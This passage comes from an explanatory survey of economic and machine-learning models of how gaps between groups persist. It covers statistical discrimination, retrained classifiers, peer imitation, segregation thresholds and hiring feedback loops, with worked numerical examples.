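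p′ = 0.8p + 0.2T(p).

The equilibrium at 0.167 is the tipping point. A group that starts at 0.10 falls to 0.086, then to 0.072, and continues towards 0. A group that starts at 0.25 rises to 0.293, then to 0.359, and continues towards 0.946.

Coate and Loury test stability with a faster process that sets the next belief to T(p), which amounts to replacing the whole workforce every round. Under this process, a group that starts at 0.95 moves to 0.933, 0.974, 0.636, 0.992 and then 0.042, which is below the tipping point, so the group collapses. The cause is overreaction. When the employer becomes slightly too lenient, the entire next generation invests less, the employer becomes much stricter, and almost everyone in the generation after that invests.

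The slope of T explains the difference between the two runs. It is about −3.2 at the top equilibrium, outside the stable range between −1 and 1. If only a share a of the group is replaced, the slope becomes 1 − a − 3.2a, which is within that range when a is below about 48%. The collapse is therefore an artefact of the time step for any workforce that turns over slowly. It might be realistic for a cohort that responds all at once, such as school-leavers reacting to last year's admission threshold. A modeller who finds oscillations should repeat the run with a smaller a before drawing conclusions from them.

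Liu, Wilson and colleagues, who extend Coate and Loury's model to retrained classifiers, give a stability condition that can mislead. They write β(p) for the difference between the acceptance rates of qualified and unqualified people when the institution responds optimally to p, and they state that an equilibrium is locally stable under full adjustment if G′(wβ(p)) < |β′(p)|. The chain rule instead gives |wG′(wβ(p))β′(p)| < 1. At the top equilibrium in the example, G′ is 1.09 and |β′| is 2.94, so their condition holds even though the equilibrium is unstable.

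### If both groups face the same rule

The stereotype in Coate and Loury's model depends on employers setting a separate threshold for each group. Liu, Wilson and colleagues point out that the gap cannot last if one rule applies to everyone and the distribution of features depends on whether people are qualified but not on their group. Both groups then have the same return to investing, so the same share of each invests.

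In the worked example, suppose A is at 0.946, B is near 0, and a single threshold now applies to both. If the groups are equally large, the pooled rate is 0.47 and about 94% of newcomers in each group invest. If A makes up a tenth of the population, the pooled rate is 0.09, which is below the tipping point, and both groups decline. The single threshold removes the gap in both cases, but it does not guarantee that the groups reach the better equilibrium.

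Institutions that apply one model to everyone still produce unequal outcomes, so Liu, Wilson and colleagues look for an explanation in features that differ between groups. Their benchmark is what machine-learning theorists call a *realizable* setting, where some available rule classifies everyone correctly. In that setting, the only equilibrium with a qualification rate above zero has a rate of G(w) in every group. For a single group, a nearly perfect rule is almost as good, provided the group's initial qualification rate is not too close to 0 or 1.

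The results change if each group has a perfect rule of its own but no rule is perfect for both. Suppose qualified members of A score above 0.5 and unqualified members score below it, while in B the dividing score is 0.7. Scores are spread evenly within each range. The groups are equally large, acceptance is worth 0.5, the costs of investing are spread evenly from 0 to 1, and the institution gains as much from a qualified person as it loses from an unqualified one. With a threshold of 0.5, the qualification rates are 50% in A and 36% in B. With a threshold of 0.7, they are 30% in A and 50% in B. In both cases the institution has no reason to move its threshold, so either group can end up ahead.

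In the model with several features, either group can settle at 80% and the other at 40%, but not if false acceptances cost the institution more than correct ones earn it. The institution then adopts the rule suited to whichever group has *fewer* qualified members, and that group invests more in the next round. Liu, Wilson and colleagues prove that this case has no stable equilibrium, only a cycle in which the groups take turns at being ahead. With the same numbers as before, the two rates swap between 80% and 40% every round. The result again depends heavily on the speed of adjustment. If a fifth of each group is replaced per round, both rates end up moving between about 58% and 62%, so the groups remain nearly equal.

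They also show that a single group can have any number of stable equilibria if no rule classifies it perfectly and costs are suitably distributed. They support this with proofs and simulations. In the simulations, they use score distributions from US credit data but assume a rule for how borrowers decide to become creditworthy, and they say this rule may not be realistic for that dataset.

### If a group's standing changes the cost

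*A Short-term Intervention for Long-term Fairness in the Labor Market* (Hu and Chen, 2017) explains how a gap between groups can persist under a common rule without any permanent difference in features. All workers draw their ability from the same distribution, but groups differ in *reputation*, the share of their members who have recently produced good outcomes at work. People in a group with a better reputation can acquire skills at lower cost, which represents their better access to resources. Reputation is part of the model's state, so this difference is historical rather than inherent.

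If firms hire everyone who has invested more than a fixed amount, a member of the lower-reputation group needs more ability to reach that level. Fewer of its members are hired, its reputation stays low, and the next generation faces the same high costs, even though firms treat equal investments equally throughout. Hu and Chen criticize such rules for taking investment as given when it is a choice that depends on unequal costs.

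Reputation has to lower costs steeply enough to sustain a gap. The groups converged in the earlier example, where the highest cost in a group was 2 − s and s was the group's qualification rate. Suppose instead that assessment is perfect, acceptance is worth 0.5, and costs have a mean of 0.9 − 0.8s and a standard deviation of 0.1. A group that starts at 60% then rises to 79% and then 99%, while a group that starts at 40% falls to 21% and then 1%. Reputation lowers costs much more steeply here, which creates a tipping point at 50%.

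Hu and Chen add a second stage to the labour market. Workers begin in a temporary market, where firms must hire the same proportion of each group, and later move to a permanent market, where firms hire on individual track records without constraint. The first stage lets in equally able people from both groups. These workers' results raise the disadvantaged group's reputation, which reduces costs for its later workers, and Hu and Chen prove that the two groups' reputations converge to a single stable value. The constraint gradually stops affecting firms' choices and could then be lifted. If firms would still hire additional skilled workers at the top wage, this outcome leaves the disadvantaged group better off than group-blind hiring does and nobody worse off.

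Coate and Loury find, by contrast, that requiring equal assignment rates can leave a stereotype in place or make it worse. The two models differ in what employers see. In Hu and Chen's model, firms observe the investment itself, so people must still invest enough to meet a lowered standard. Employers in Coate and Loury's model see only a noisy score, so people who have not invested at all can pass if the standard is low enough.

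### If the employer chooses what to look at

In the models so far, the employer receives a test score for free. But screening takes time, and an employer who can choose how closely to examine each candidate may prefer an unequal outcome. *Rationally Inattentive Statistical Discrimination* studies an employer who must promote one of two identical workers, Michael or Wendy. Each worker decides whether to make a costly effort that raises their chance of being productive. The employer can acquire any kind of information about them, but more information costs more.

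The result depends on how demanding attention is for the employer. If it is undemanding, the only equilibrium is impartial and both workers invest. If it is very demanding, the only equilibrium is impartial and neither worker invests. In between, there is also an equilibrium in which the employer favours Michael unless Wendy is strictly more productive, so Michael invests and Wendy does not. The employer earns more in this equilibrium than in an impartial one where neither worker invests.

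To see why, suppose a worker is productive with probability 0.7 with effort and 0.3 without, and a productive employee is worth 1 to the employer. If neither worker makes the effort, at least one of them is productive with probability 1 − 0.7² = 0.51, so the employer cannot earn more than 0.51 even with free and perfect information. If only Michael makes the effort, the employer could promote him without looking and earn 0.7 on average, so any equilibrium of this kind is worth at least 0.7. An impartial equilibrium in which both made the effort could be worth up to 0.91, but the employer cannot reward effort in both when attention is expensive.

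This changes how we can expect employers to respond to a gap. In Coate and Loury's model, employers lose from the stereotype and would gain if they could coordinate to end it, but an inattentive employer awarding a single promotion may have a reason to maintain the gap. The finding also shows that lowering the cost of screening, for instance through automation, need not reduce discrimination steadily. If that cost starts very high, a moderate fall can make the unequal equilibrium possible for the first time.

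Competition for one place is important to this result. In *Equilibrium Screening and Categorical Inequality*, Fosgerau, Sethi and Weibull model a screener who decides how carefully to examine candidates from different categories. They also find that there are typically several equilibria and that identical people can receive different treatment. But their screener judges each candidate individually, so the groups do not compete for attention in the same way.

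In *Complementary Bias* (Craig and Fryer, 2017), firms try to infer whether workers have invested in skills, while workers try to infer whether firms have made the investments that workers need to thrive there. Low expectations on either side can sustain a gap, which makes its source harder to identify, because members of B might avoid a firm that doesn't have a low opinion of them.

### A false belief that survives the evidence

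In Coate and Loury's model, employers are right about how many people are qualified. *Implicit Incentive Provision with Misspecified Learning* (Echenique and Li, 2025) instead models a society with a false belief about a group. Two students, Alice and Bob, are identical, but their school and future employers are certain that Alice has less innate ability. When she does better than they expected, they conclude that studying must be unusually effective for her. They never revise their belief about her ability, because this explanation fits her results equally well.

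In the model, a person's result is the sum of ability, the effect of effort, and noise. An evaluator decides how intensively to assess people, and closer assessment makes effort more rewarding because it makes the result a better signal. Let μ be true average ability, μ̂ the fixed belief about it, and E(h, b) the effect of effort if the intensity of assessment is h and the productivity of effort is b. In a steady state, the belief about productivity b̂ must satisfy

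μ̂ + E(h, b̂) = μ + E(h, b).

If society underestimates ability by some amount, it overestimates the effect of effort by exactly the same amount.

Suppose that effort a adds ba to the result, where b is productivity, and reduces a person's payoff by a²/2. If the evaluator assesses people with intensity h, they choose a = hb. The evaluator values the effect of effort and pays 4h² for assessment, so the best intensity is b̂²/8, where b̂ is society's estimate of productivity. True productivity is 2. For a group that society judges correctly, intensity is 0.5 and effort is 1. If society underestimates a group's ability by 0.3, it comes to believe that the group's productivity is 2.13. The evaluator then raises intensity to 0.57, and effort rises to 1.13, though society thinks it is 1.21. If the market pays only for perceived ability, the group still earns 0.3 less on average despite working harder.

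Overestimating ability has less predictable effects. Because results are then worse than expected, society concludes that effort achieves little, and the evaluator assesses people less. People respond by working less, which appears to confirm the conclusion. With the same numbers but an overestimate of 0.3, the belief about productivity settles at 1.81 if it starts above 0.86, and falls to the lowest value that society considers possible if it starts below. Echenique and Li prove that society almost surely ends up at one of the stable equilibria in a version of the model where beliefs develop over time.

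The people in this model are alike by nature, but the model fails the label-swap test if society misjudges only one group, because no evidence can change the fixed belief. It therefore assumes a prejudice about ability and explains only how that prejudice spreads to beliefs about effort and to actual effort. The model also implies that a group's good results do not show that a stereotype has disappeared, since the stereotype may be one of the reasons its members work so hard.

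### Which group ends up behind

The usual objection to these theories is that they do not predict which group will be disadvantaged. Onuchic (2023), in *Recent Contributions to Theories of Discrimination*, agrees that economic theory has little to offer on this point. Most of the papers she surveys also do not explain why people distinguish by race or sex rather than by some other trait. A few make group size the deciding factor, so that minorities are treated differently from majorities, but size plays no role in the model of Michael and Wendy.

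The objection is correct, and it applies to every symmetric model. If A at 95% and B at 0% is an equilibrium, so is the reverse. Which group falls behind depends on the starting state, and therefore on history. As with the temporary discriminatory law in the previous section, a group pushed below the tipping point, here 0.167, stays behind after the law changes.

A false initial belief alone can create a lasting gap between equal groups only if something prevents employers from correcting it in time. Suppose that group B's actual rate is 0.946, but employers believe it is 0.10 and set their threshold accordingly. Only 3% of newcomers then invest. If a fifth of the group is replaced each round, its actual rate falls to 0.76 after one round. Employers who looked at the evidence at that point would lower their threshold, and the group would recover. They would have to keep the false belief for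 nine rounds before the group fell below the tipping point and proved them right.

The historical explanation also needs evidence, because a modeller who can choose the starting beliefs freely can account for any ranking of the groups after the fact. It can be tested by setting the starting state independently, from records of past hiring, schooling or lending, and checking whether the model reproduces how the gap developed from there.

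## Model people who copy successful peers

People can only invest when the expected reward exceeds the cost if they know the reward. Coate and Loury's workers know it, but few loan applicants know a bank's threshold or can work out what a better credit history would be worth to them. Raab and Liu instead assume that people copy those in their own community who seem to be doing well. Unlike Coate and Loury's response rule, this one allows a gap to last indefinitely under a single threshold, even if the groups differ only in size and starting qualification rate.

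### A bank and several isolated communities

In their running example, a regional bank offers a standard loan to several communities, and everyone applies. Scores depend on whether people are qualified but not on their community. Before each round, the bank retrains on the whole region and chooses the most profitable threshold x for everyone. It uses the same condition as Coate and Loury's employer, with the qualification rate of the whole population, s̄, in place of the belief about one group:

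f_q(x)/f_u(x) = (ℓ/g) × (1 − s̄)/s̄,

where f_q and f_u are as before, g is the bank's gain from a good loan and ℓ is its loss from a bad one. The bank lowers its threshold when s̄ rises.

People then reconsider whether to be qualified. Let W_q be the average success of qualified people, given how often the bank accepts them, and W_u that of unqualified people. A community with qualification rate s moves to

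s′ = sW_q / [sW_q + (1 − s)W_u].

This is the *replicator equation*, an established model of evolution without mutation. The denominator is the community's average success, so qualification spreads if qualified people are more successful than average. In a literal reading of the equation, each person picks a role model from their own community, with probability proportional to the role model's success, and copies the role model's qualification status.

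Suppose qualified people have an average success of 3 and unqualified people 2. In a community where 40% are qualified, the two behaviours have weights of 0.4 × 3 = 1.2 and 0.6 × 2 = 1.2, so half of the chosen role models are qualified and the rate rises to 50%. If 10% are qualified, the weights are 0.3 and 1.8, and the rate rises to just 14%. Qualified people are equally successful in both communities, but people in the second see fewer of them.

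"Success" here means how strongly an outcome invites imitation, which may differ from how much it benefits the person. Raab and Liu give the example of a friend who qualifies for a loan and now runs a small business. Someone whose unqualified neighbours received loans and seem to be profiting from speculation may conclude that qualifying wastes resources.

The bank in this model recalculates its best threshold every round rather than imitating others. A modeller can apply the replicator equation to institutions too, as *Collective dynamics of strategic classification* (2025) does. In that paper's model, institutions switch between moderate and harsh algorithms while users adapt, partly by faking their features.

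### Why the gap persists

The simplest way to see what happens to a gap is to follow each group's odds of qualification, s/(1 − s). The replicator equation also gives the unqualified share in the next round, which is (1 − s)W_u divided by the same denominator. Dividing one share by the other gives

s′/(1 − s′) = (W_q/W_u) × s/(1 − s).

Under a common threshold, W_q/W_u is the same for both groups, because their members have the same chances of acceptance given their qualification. Each round therefore multiplies both groups' odds by the same factor, and the ratio between them,

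[s_A/(1 − s_A)] / [s_B/(1 − s_B)],

never changes. If A starts at 60% and B at 20%, their odds are 1.5 and 0.25, and the odds ratio remains 6 forever. The derivation does not depend on how the bank chooses its threshold. A bank that set it carelessly, or lent by lottery, would preserve the ratio just as well.

The bank's retraining determines the overall qualification rate. Unless every group is entirely qualified or entirely unqualified, rates stop changing only when W_q = W_u. Whether this holds depends on the threshold, which depends only on s̄. Equilibrium thus requires a particular overall rate, but not a particular rate for each group. If the required rate is 0.43 and the groups are equally large, they could both be at 0.43, or be at 0.50 and 0.36, or at 0.63 and 0.23. All such pairs lie on a straight line in a plot of one group's rate against the other's.

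Raab and Liu show that this line can be stable only against shocks that change the overall rate. If a shock raises the overall rate, the bank lowers its threshold, which can make qualification less attractive until the overall rate returns to its old level. A shock that raises one group's rate and lowers the other's by the same amount leaves the threshold unchanged, so nothing reverses it. Mathematicians call such a state *neutrally stable*. Each round multiplies a small displacement along the line by exactly 1.

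Whether the odds ratio stays exactly constant depends on the updating rule. If only some people reconsider in each round, the ratio drifts a little while the rates are changing. The line of equilibria stays the same, because it depends only on the condition W_q = W_u.

### A worked example

Raab and Liu illustrate the model with two equally large groups and the score distributions from the previous section. They set ℓ/g to 0.8, and the success of each outcome is as follows.

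| | Accepted | Refused |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Unqualified | 5.5 | 0.1 |

With groups that start at 60% and 20%, these parameters give the following path.

| Round | Threshold | Rate in A | Rate in B | Overall rate | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.091 | 0.600 | 0.200 | 0.400 | 0.400 |
| 1 | 0.060 | 0.618 | 0.212 | 0.415 | 0.406 |
| 2 | 0.045 | 0.626 | 0.218 | 0.422 | 0.408 |
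| Long run | 0.031 | 0.634 | 0.224 | 0.429 | 0.410 |

The overall rate moves about halfway from its current value to 0.429 in each round. At the final threshold, the bank accepts 83% of qualified people, whose average success is 0.83 × 1.0 + 0.17 × 0.5, or about 0.92. It accepts only 15% of unqualified people, but their average success is also about 0.92 because acceptance is worth so much to them. People therefore have no reason to prefer qualified role models to unqualified ones, or the reverse, and both groups' rates stop changing.

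The bank then lends to 58% of A and 30% of B. Equalized odds still holds in every round, as it must when both groups face the same threshold and have the same distribution of scores given qualification. Raab and Liu use this as a counterexample to the hope that satisfying equalized odds will eventually bring the underlying rates together.

Because the overall rate is fixed in the long run, one group's rate can rise permanently only if the other's falls. Suppose a one-off training programme raises B's rate from 0.22 to 0.35. The bank becomes more lenient, qualification becomes less attractive in both groups, and A's rate settles at about 0.57 and B's at about 0.29. About half of B's gain lasts, but A ends up lower than before. In the tipping-point model, by contrast, a temporary programme either fails completely or starts a recovery that continues without it.

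Group size does not affect the odds ratio, but it does affect the groups' final qualification rates. If A makes up 90% of the population and the starting rates are again 0.60 and 0.20, the overall rate starts at 0.56, which is too high to last. The bank is lenient because most people in the large group are qualified, so unqualified people do well in both groups. A's rate falls to 0.46 and B's to 0.13.

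The gap between communities is generally larger than the gap an auditor would find between races. Suppose the two communities are equally large, with 80% of white residents in A and 80% of Black residents in B, the same division that gave a dissimilarity index of 0.6 in the earlier example. At the equilibrium above, 55% of white and 31% of Black residents are qualified. This racial gap is 0.6 times the gap between the communities, and it arises even though nobody in the model pays attention to race.

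### How much depends on the payoffs

The example assigns a value of 5.5 to getting a loan while unqualified, but only 1.0 to getting one while qualified. The lasting gap depends partly on these values.

A stable line requires qualification to become less attractive as the bank lowers its threshold. Raab and Liu prove that the difference W_q − W_u, plotted against the threshold, has at most one peak. The stable line occurs where the difference crosses zero on its way up to that peak, so the difference must be negative at very low thresholds, where the bank accepts almost everyone. The stable line can therefore exist only if an accepted person does better unqualified than qualified.

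This condition alone is fairly plausible. If both kinds of borrower receive the same loan and only the qualified have paid for training, the unqualified are better off. The same is true in Coate and Loury's model, where a worker who gets the better job without investing saves the cost of investing. A ratio of 5.5 to 1 is much harder to defend, but the condition does not require it.

Raab and Liu include two other sets of payoffs in an appendix. In the first, acceptance is worth 1.5 to unqualified people and 1.0 to qualified people, while refusal is worth 0.5 and 0.1 respectively. The bank's gain from a good loan equals its loss from a bad one. Solving the model with these payoffs gives a stable overall rate of 0.87 and a tipping point at 0.10. Groups that start at 60% and 20% end at about 96% and 78%, so the gap persists but is less than half as large as in the main example.

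In the second, unqualified people get 0.5 whether or not the bank accepts them, while qualified people get 1.5 if accepted and 0.1 if refused. This produces a tipping point at an overall rate of about 47%, rather than a stable line. Groups starting at 60% and 20% are below it on average, and both decline towards zero. If they started at 70% and 30%, both would rise towards 100%. The gap vanishes both times even though the odds ratio stays constant, because a fixed odds ratio implies only a tiny difference when rates are near 0% or 100%. With an odds ratio of 6, for example, B could be at 99% and A at 99.8%.

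Imitation within isolated groups is therefore enough to preserve the odds ratio, but the payoffs determine whether that ratio means a large or negligible gap. Raab and Liu chose these payoffs to illustrate the model and did not estimate them from data, so the gap of 41 percentage points is not an empirical estimate.

### Why other response rules erase the gap

Raab and Liu also combine their bank with the response rule of Zhang and colleagues, giving both groups the same probabilities. A qualified person remains qualified with probability 0.8 after acceptance and 0.1 after refusal. An unqualified person becomes qualified with probability 0.5 after acceptance and 0.2 after refusal. If p_q and p_u are the resulting averages for qualified and unqualified people, each group's next rate is

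s′ = sp_q + (1 − s)p_u,

and the gap between the groups is multiplied by p_q − p_u. With these numbers the multiplier cannot exceed 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. A gap of 0.4 falls to at most 0.24 after one round and is below 0.02 after six.

Under this rule, two unqualified people whom the bank has refused have the same chance of improving, whichever group they belong to. Under imitation, the one in A has a better chance, even though the groups have no innate differences, because more of the possible role models in A are qualified.

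Researchers could look for this difference between the rules in data by comparing people with the same qualification and the same past decisions. If those in better-qualified communities are more likely to become or remain qualified, that would favour a response rule with peer influence. The evidence would not be conclusive, since better-qualified communities may also have better schools or more jobs.

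### What a little mixing does

Raab and Liu call strict isolation the "most tenuous assumption" of their model. They conjecture that even relatively weak exchange between groups would close the gap. One can check this for two groups on the line of equilibria. Suppose that each group draws a share m of its role models from the other group. Since both behaviours are equally successful on the line, people are as likely to copy a qualified person as to meet one, and the next rates are

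s_A′ = (1 − m)s_A + ms_B and s_B′ = (1 − m)s_B + ms_A.

Subtracting one from the other shows that the gap is multiplied by 1 − 2m each round. If the groups are equally large, the overall rate does not change, so the groups move towards each other along the line. The gap halves in about seven rounds if m is 5%, about 34 rounds if m is 1%, and about 350 rounds if m is 0.1%.

The conjecture is right in this example, but the gap may take a long time to close. With 1% mixing, it halves in about 33 years if a round is a year, and in more than 800 years if a round is a 25-year generation. Over the period a bank's records cover, weakly connected communities would look much like isolated ones.

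The gap is fragile because nothing in the model restores it once it starts to close. Mixing is only one thing that could start to close it. If 2% of people ignored their neighbours and decided by calculating the expected reward, which is the same in both groups, the gap would shrink about as fast as with 1% mixing.

*Inequality's Economic and Social Roots* (Jackson, 2025) reviews research on how people's social networks affect inequality. People associate mostly with others of similar background, a tendency known as *homophily*. Friends and relatives pass on information, opportunities and norms of behaviour, which can all stay within one part of a divided network. For example, someone with no friends in an industry that recruits through referrals is effectively shut out of it. Homophily also ties a community's young people to its older members, so disadvantages can pass from one generation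 to the next.

Chetty, Jackson and others found that a measure of how little people sort themselves by socio-economic status predicts two thirds of the differences in upward mobility between communities. This is strong evidence that divided networks are associated with low mobility. It does not provide a value for m, because a friend from another group may pass on a job lead without becoming a role model. The divisions measured are also socio-economic, and may not match the groups a lender or regulator compares.

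Policy could also change the boundaries between groups. Raab and Liu leave open whether a rule that treats demographic groups differently might lead people to learn mainly from peers in their own group. In the equations, such a policy would lower m, which they fix at zero.

### Peer effects that survive mixing

In *Group Inequality* (2014), Samuel Bowles, Glenn Loury and Rajiv Sethi show that a gap between groups can persist despite substantial contact between them. Their model has no scoring system. Employers observe who is skilled and do not discriminate, nobody has trouble borrowing, and ability has the same distribution in both groups. Skilled workers earn a premium that falls as they become more common. Acquiring skills is easier for abler people and for those who know more skilled people.

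The groups differ only in whom their members know. A share η of each person's contacts comes from their own group, and the rest come from the whole population at random. If s_A is the skilled share of group A and s̄ that of the population, the skilled share among A's contacts is

σ_A = ηs_A + (1 − η)s̄.

Segregation is complete at η = 1, and at η = 0 both groups have the same mix of contacts.

Now suppose the groups are almost equal. Let P be the increase in the share of people who invest per unit of increase in the skilled share of their contacts, with the wage premium held constant. A small gap s_A − s_B produces a gap of η(s_A − s_B) among contacts, and so a gap of ηP(s_A − s_B) in the next generation. It grows if

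η > 1/P.

This is the segregation threshold, above which equality is unstable and even a negligible difference between the groups will grow. Small gaps close below the threshold, or at any level of segregation if P is less than 1.

In an invented example, the premium is 0.5 when half of all workers are skilled. Training costs are normally distributed with mean 0.75 − 0.5σ and standard deviation 0.1, where σ is the skilled share of a person's contacts. If σ is one half, the mean cost equals the premium and half of the group invests. P is then about 2, so the threshold is close to η = 0.5. If the groups are equally large, one group's gain offsets the other's loss and the premium stays at 0.5.

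| Contacts from the other group | η | Long-run skilled shares |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.8 | 97% and 3% |
| 20% | 0.6 | 86% and 14% |
| 30% | 0.4 | 50% and 50% |

If a fifth of each person's contacts are in the other group, groups that start at 51% and 49% still end up at 86% and 14%. In Raab and Liu's model, the same mixing would cut the gap between the groups by 40% every round.

The two models differ in how strongly a group's current rate affects its next one. On Raab and Liu's line, a small change in one group's rate carries over in full if the other group's rate changes by the opposite amount. With any dilution by outsiders, only part of the change carries over, and the gap closes. In the example just given, a change in the contacts' skilled share produces a change about twice as large in the next generation, so the effect can be diluted by almost half before the gap starts to close.

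Bowles, Loury and Sethi find that the effect of integration past the threshold depends on the size of the disadvantaged group. If that group is small enough, integration can lower the cost of acquiring skills for both groups. If it is large, integration can raise costs for everyone and reduce the number of skilled workers.

Peer effects can also operate alongside employers' beliefs. *Statistical Discrimination with Neighborhood Effects* (Chaudhuri and Sethi, 2003) presents a model of statistical discrimination in which people's neighbours affect their cost of acquiring skills. As long as employers' negative stereotype survives, more integration raises skill levels in the disadvantaged group and lowers them in the advantaged one. With enough integration, the stereotype can become unsustainable. Segregation can therefore help maintain an employer's accurate but self-fulfilling belief, even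 if the employer has no influence over where people live.

*Fixed Points and Stochastic Meritocracies* (Pokharel, Sen and colleagues, 2025) similarly distinguishes gaps that fade from gaps that last. It models a college with places for less than half of the population. Each person has high or low potential, which the college observes perfectly. The college fills its places with high-potential people first and admits them at the same rate in both groups. Those it admits are likely to have high potential in the next generation, and those it turns away are less likely to.

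In their first version, the groups gain equally from college and lose equally from missing it, and a gap disappears on average. For a simplified estimate of how quickly, suppose the college has too few places for everyone with high potential and admits a share a of them. If the chance of high potential in the next generation is p after college and q without it, the gap is multiplied by a(p − q) each generation. With half of the high-potential people admitted and probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2, the multiplier is 0.35. This multiplier is higher when college makes more of a difference, which fits Pokharel and colleagues' finding that gaps last longer when the programme matters more.

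In the second version, members of whichever group is ahead are slightly more likely to acquire or keep high potential. Pokharel and colleagues call this an *affinity advantage* and suggest it could come from greater visibility or from support networks that favour their own members. The advantage renews the gap in each generation, so one group stays ahead permanently. The rule treats both groups alike, because either would get the advantage if it were ahead.

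This rule is cruder than the one in *Group Inequality*, where a small lead has a small effect and the gap grows only if segregation exceeds the threshold. The affinity model gives the leading group the advantage however small its lead, so it assumes part of the amplification that *Group Inequality* derives. Pokharel and colleagues obtain similar results in simulations where merit is a continuous score. The lasting gap is therefore less likely to come from having only two levels of potential, but the simulations are not evidence that real groups receive such an advantage.

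### When copying takes effort

In the models so far, people either copy a role model without effort or find training easier because of the people they know. In *On the Long-term Impact of Algorithmic Decision Policies* (Heidari, Nanda and Gummadi, 2019), people can choose a role model from everyone in a dataset, but some role models are harder to copy than others. Each person picks the one who offers the largest reward minus effort, and copies them only if that difference is positive.

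The effort needed to improve on a feature depends on a person's rank within their own group. Suppose a certain number of study hours is at the 70th percentile of group A but the 95th percentile of group B. To reach it, a median student has to climb 20 percentile points in A and 45 in B. Heidari and colleagues justify this measure by attributing differences between groups to circumstances, not to inherent ability. They reason that if few people in a group have ever reached some level, it must be hard to reach given that group's circumstances.

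This makes imitating members of another group costly but still possible. The cost of reaching a level can also fall as more of the group reaches it. The starting distributions can therefore explain the unequal effort, unless the modeller also gives the groups different fixed costs, which the general formula allows.

Heidari and colleagues applied the rule to student performance data, using models that predicted grades, and measured how far apart men's and women's qualifications were before and after people responded. Some models increased the separation and others decreased it. They then trained models with fairness constraints of varying strength. A weak constraint could reduce the clustering of women's qualifications considerably, but stronger ones could leave it higher than at the start.

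Heidari and colleagues explain the reversal by two opposing effects. A constraint that gives some women better predictions makes them role models for others, but it also gives those women less reason to improve, since they already have the prediction they wanted. Which effect is larger depends on the data. The students' responses come from the assumed rule, and Heidari and colleagues suggest experiments with human subjects to find out whether people actually choose role models this way.

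## Model a system that learns only from the people it accepts or keeps

In the models of the last two sections, a gap lasts because people respond to decisions by becoming more or less qualified. A gap in acceptance can also last even if nobody's qualifications change. A lender finds out whether people repay only by lending to them, and a speech recogniser gets better at an accent only while people with that accent keep using it. If such a system starts with less information about one group, its own decisions can prevent it from getting more.

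### What selective labels hide

When outcomes are recorded only for accepted people, the data can reveal wrongful acceptances but never wrongful refusals. Suppose 95% of the people in each group would repay, and a bank breaks even at 90%. The bank makes 100 trial loans to group A and ten to group B, and keeps lending to a group only if at least 90% of its trial borrowers repaid. Group A has about a 1% chance of failing this test, and group B about a 9% chance. If the bank wrongly stops lending to a group, it won't discover the mistake, because no new loans can improve the group's record. If a group whose true repayment rate was below 90% had passed the trial instead, later defaults would have exposed the mistake.

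Selective labels can also bias the data the system does have. Suppose that half of the applicants with a certain score make a good impression at interview and repay 90% of the time, while the other half repay 50% of the time. A loan officer accepts only the first half and does not record why. A model trained on the records will predict 90% repayment at that score, though the true rate for all applicants with that score is 70%. In the hiring models below, firms select only on information they record, so they avoid this bias, but they have too little data about one of the groups.

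### A firm that judges best the groups it hires from

In *The Feedback Loop of Statistical Discrimination*, Baek and Makhdoumi model a firm that evaluates applicants more accurately if it has recently hired from their group. Differences in accuracy therefore develop from past hiring, whereas Phelps took them as given.

In each round, a group of size P applies. Skill S follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, the same in every group. The firm sees O = S + noise, where the noise has variance v. It knows v, so by Bayes' rule its estimate of an applicant's skill is

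E[S | O] = O/(1 + v).

It hires everyone whose expected skill exceeds a fixed bar τ, which is above the average skill of 0. Expected skill has variance 1/(1 + v) across the group, so the share hired is

q = 1 − Φ(τ√(1 + v)),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. The noise in the next round depends on how many people the firm has just hired:

v′ = 1/(Pq)^b,

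where b is a positive constant.

If the firm has poor information about a group, it sensibly treats an impressive application as partly luck and moves its estimate towards the average. The average is below the bar, so the firm hires fewer people from the group, and its information gets worse. This loop depends on the firm being selective. If the bar were at −1, poor information would raise the share hired from 84% towards 100%, because the firm would also treat a bad application as partly bad luck. The model therefore suits competitive jobs better than jobs that most applicants get.

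Baek and Makhdoumi give two reasons why hiring should help a firm assess later applicants more accurately. The firm can use its employees' performance as training data, and employees can help with the assessments. For example, alumni know what counts as a good grade at their old university. Neither benefit lasts, because employees leave, and applicants and the skills that firms want keep changing. In the basic model, only the previous round's hires affect accuracy.

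For a group of given size, they prove that hiring from the group always dies out if the bar is too high. If the bar is lower, there are exactly two stable outcomes, a positive hiring rate and a rate of zero, and the group reaches one or the other depending on which side of a tipping point the noise variance falls. Each group goes through this process separately. When the groups are the same size, the model passes the label-swap test because the accuracy of the firm's judgement is part of the state.

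### An example with a tipping point near 4

Let the bar be 1, b = 1 and P = 20, so the next noise variance is 0.05/q. The units of group size are arbitrary. Two groups with identical skills differ only in how well the firm can judge them at the start.

| Round | Noise variance, group A | Share of A hired | Noise variance, group B | Share of B hired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 3.50 | 1.7% | 4.50 | 1.0% |
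| 1 | 2.95 | 2.3% | 5.26 | 0.6% |
| 2 | 2.13 | 3.8% | 8.09 | 0.1% |
| 3 | 1.30 | 6.5% | 38.9 | almost 0 |
| 4 | 0.77 | 9.1% | over 100 million | almost 0 |
| Long run | 0.43 | 11.6% | grows without limit | 0 |

The tipping point is a variance of about 4.04. At the start, the hiring rates differ by less than one percentage point, which an auditor might well dismiss as noise. In both groups, 15.9% of applicants have a skill above 1, so the firm overlooks some good applicants even in group A.

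Because old data expire, a group can also lose a secure position. The tipping point corresponds to a hiring rate of about 1.2%. If a recession cuts hiring from A to 1% for a single round, the noise variance in the next round is 5, and hiring from A then declines to zero even though the firm has returned to its normal bar. A longer memory protects against this. In an extension of the model, the new variance is a weighted average of 0.05/q and the old variance, which leaves the tipping point unchanged. With a weight of 0.2 on 0.05/q, the same recession raises A's variance only to about 1.35, and hiring from A recovers.

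Another extension caps the noise, for instance because the firm can apply some of what it has learned from other groups. If the cap is below the tipping point, every group ends up at the higher hiring rate. A cap of 5 would be too high to help much, because B would settle there with a hiring rate of 0.7%.

Applicants in the basic model make no choices. In an extension, they can raise their skill through effort, and the two outcomes remain. If the firm never hires from a group, people in that group make no effort, so a gap that began with the firm's ignorance becomes a real difference in skill.

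### Why small groups do worse

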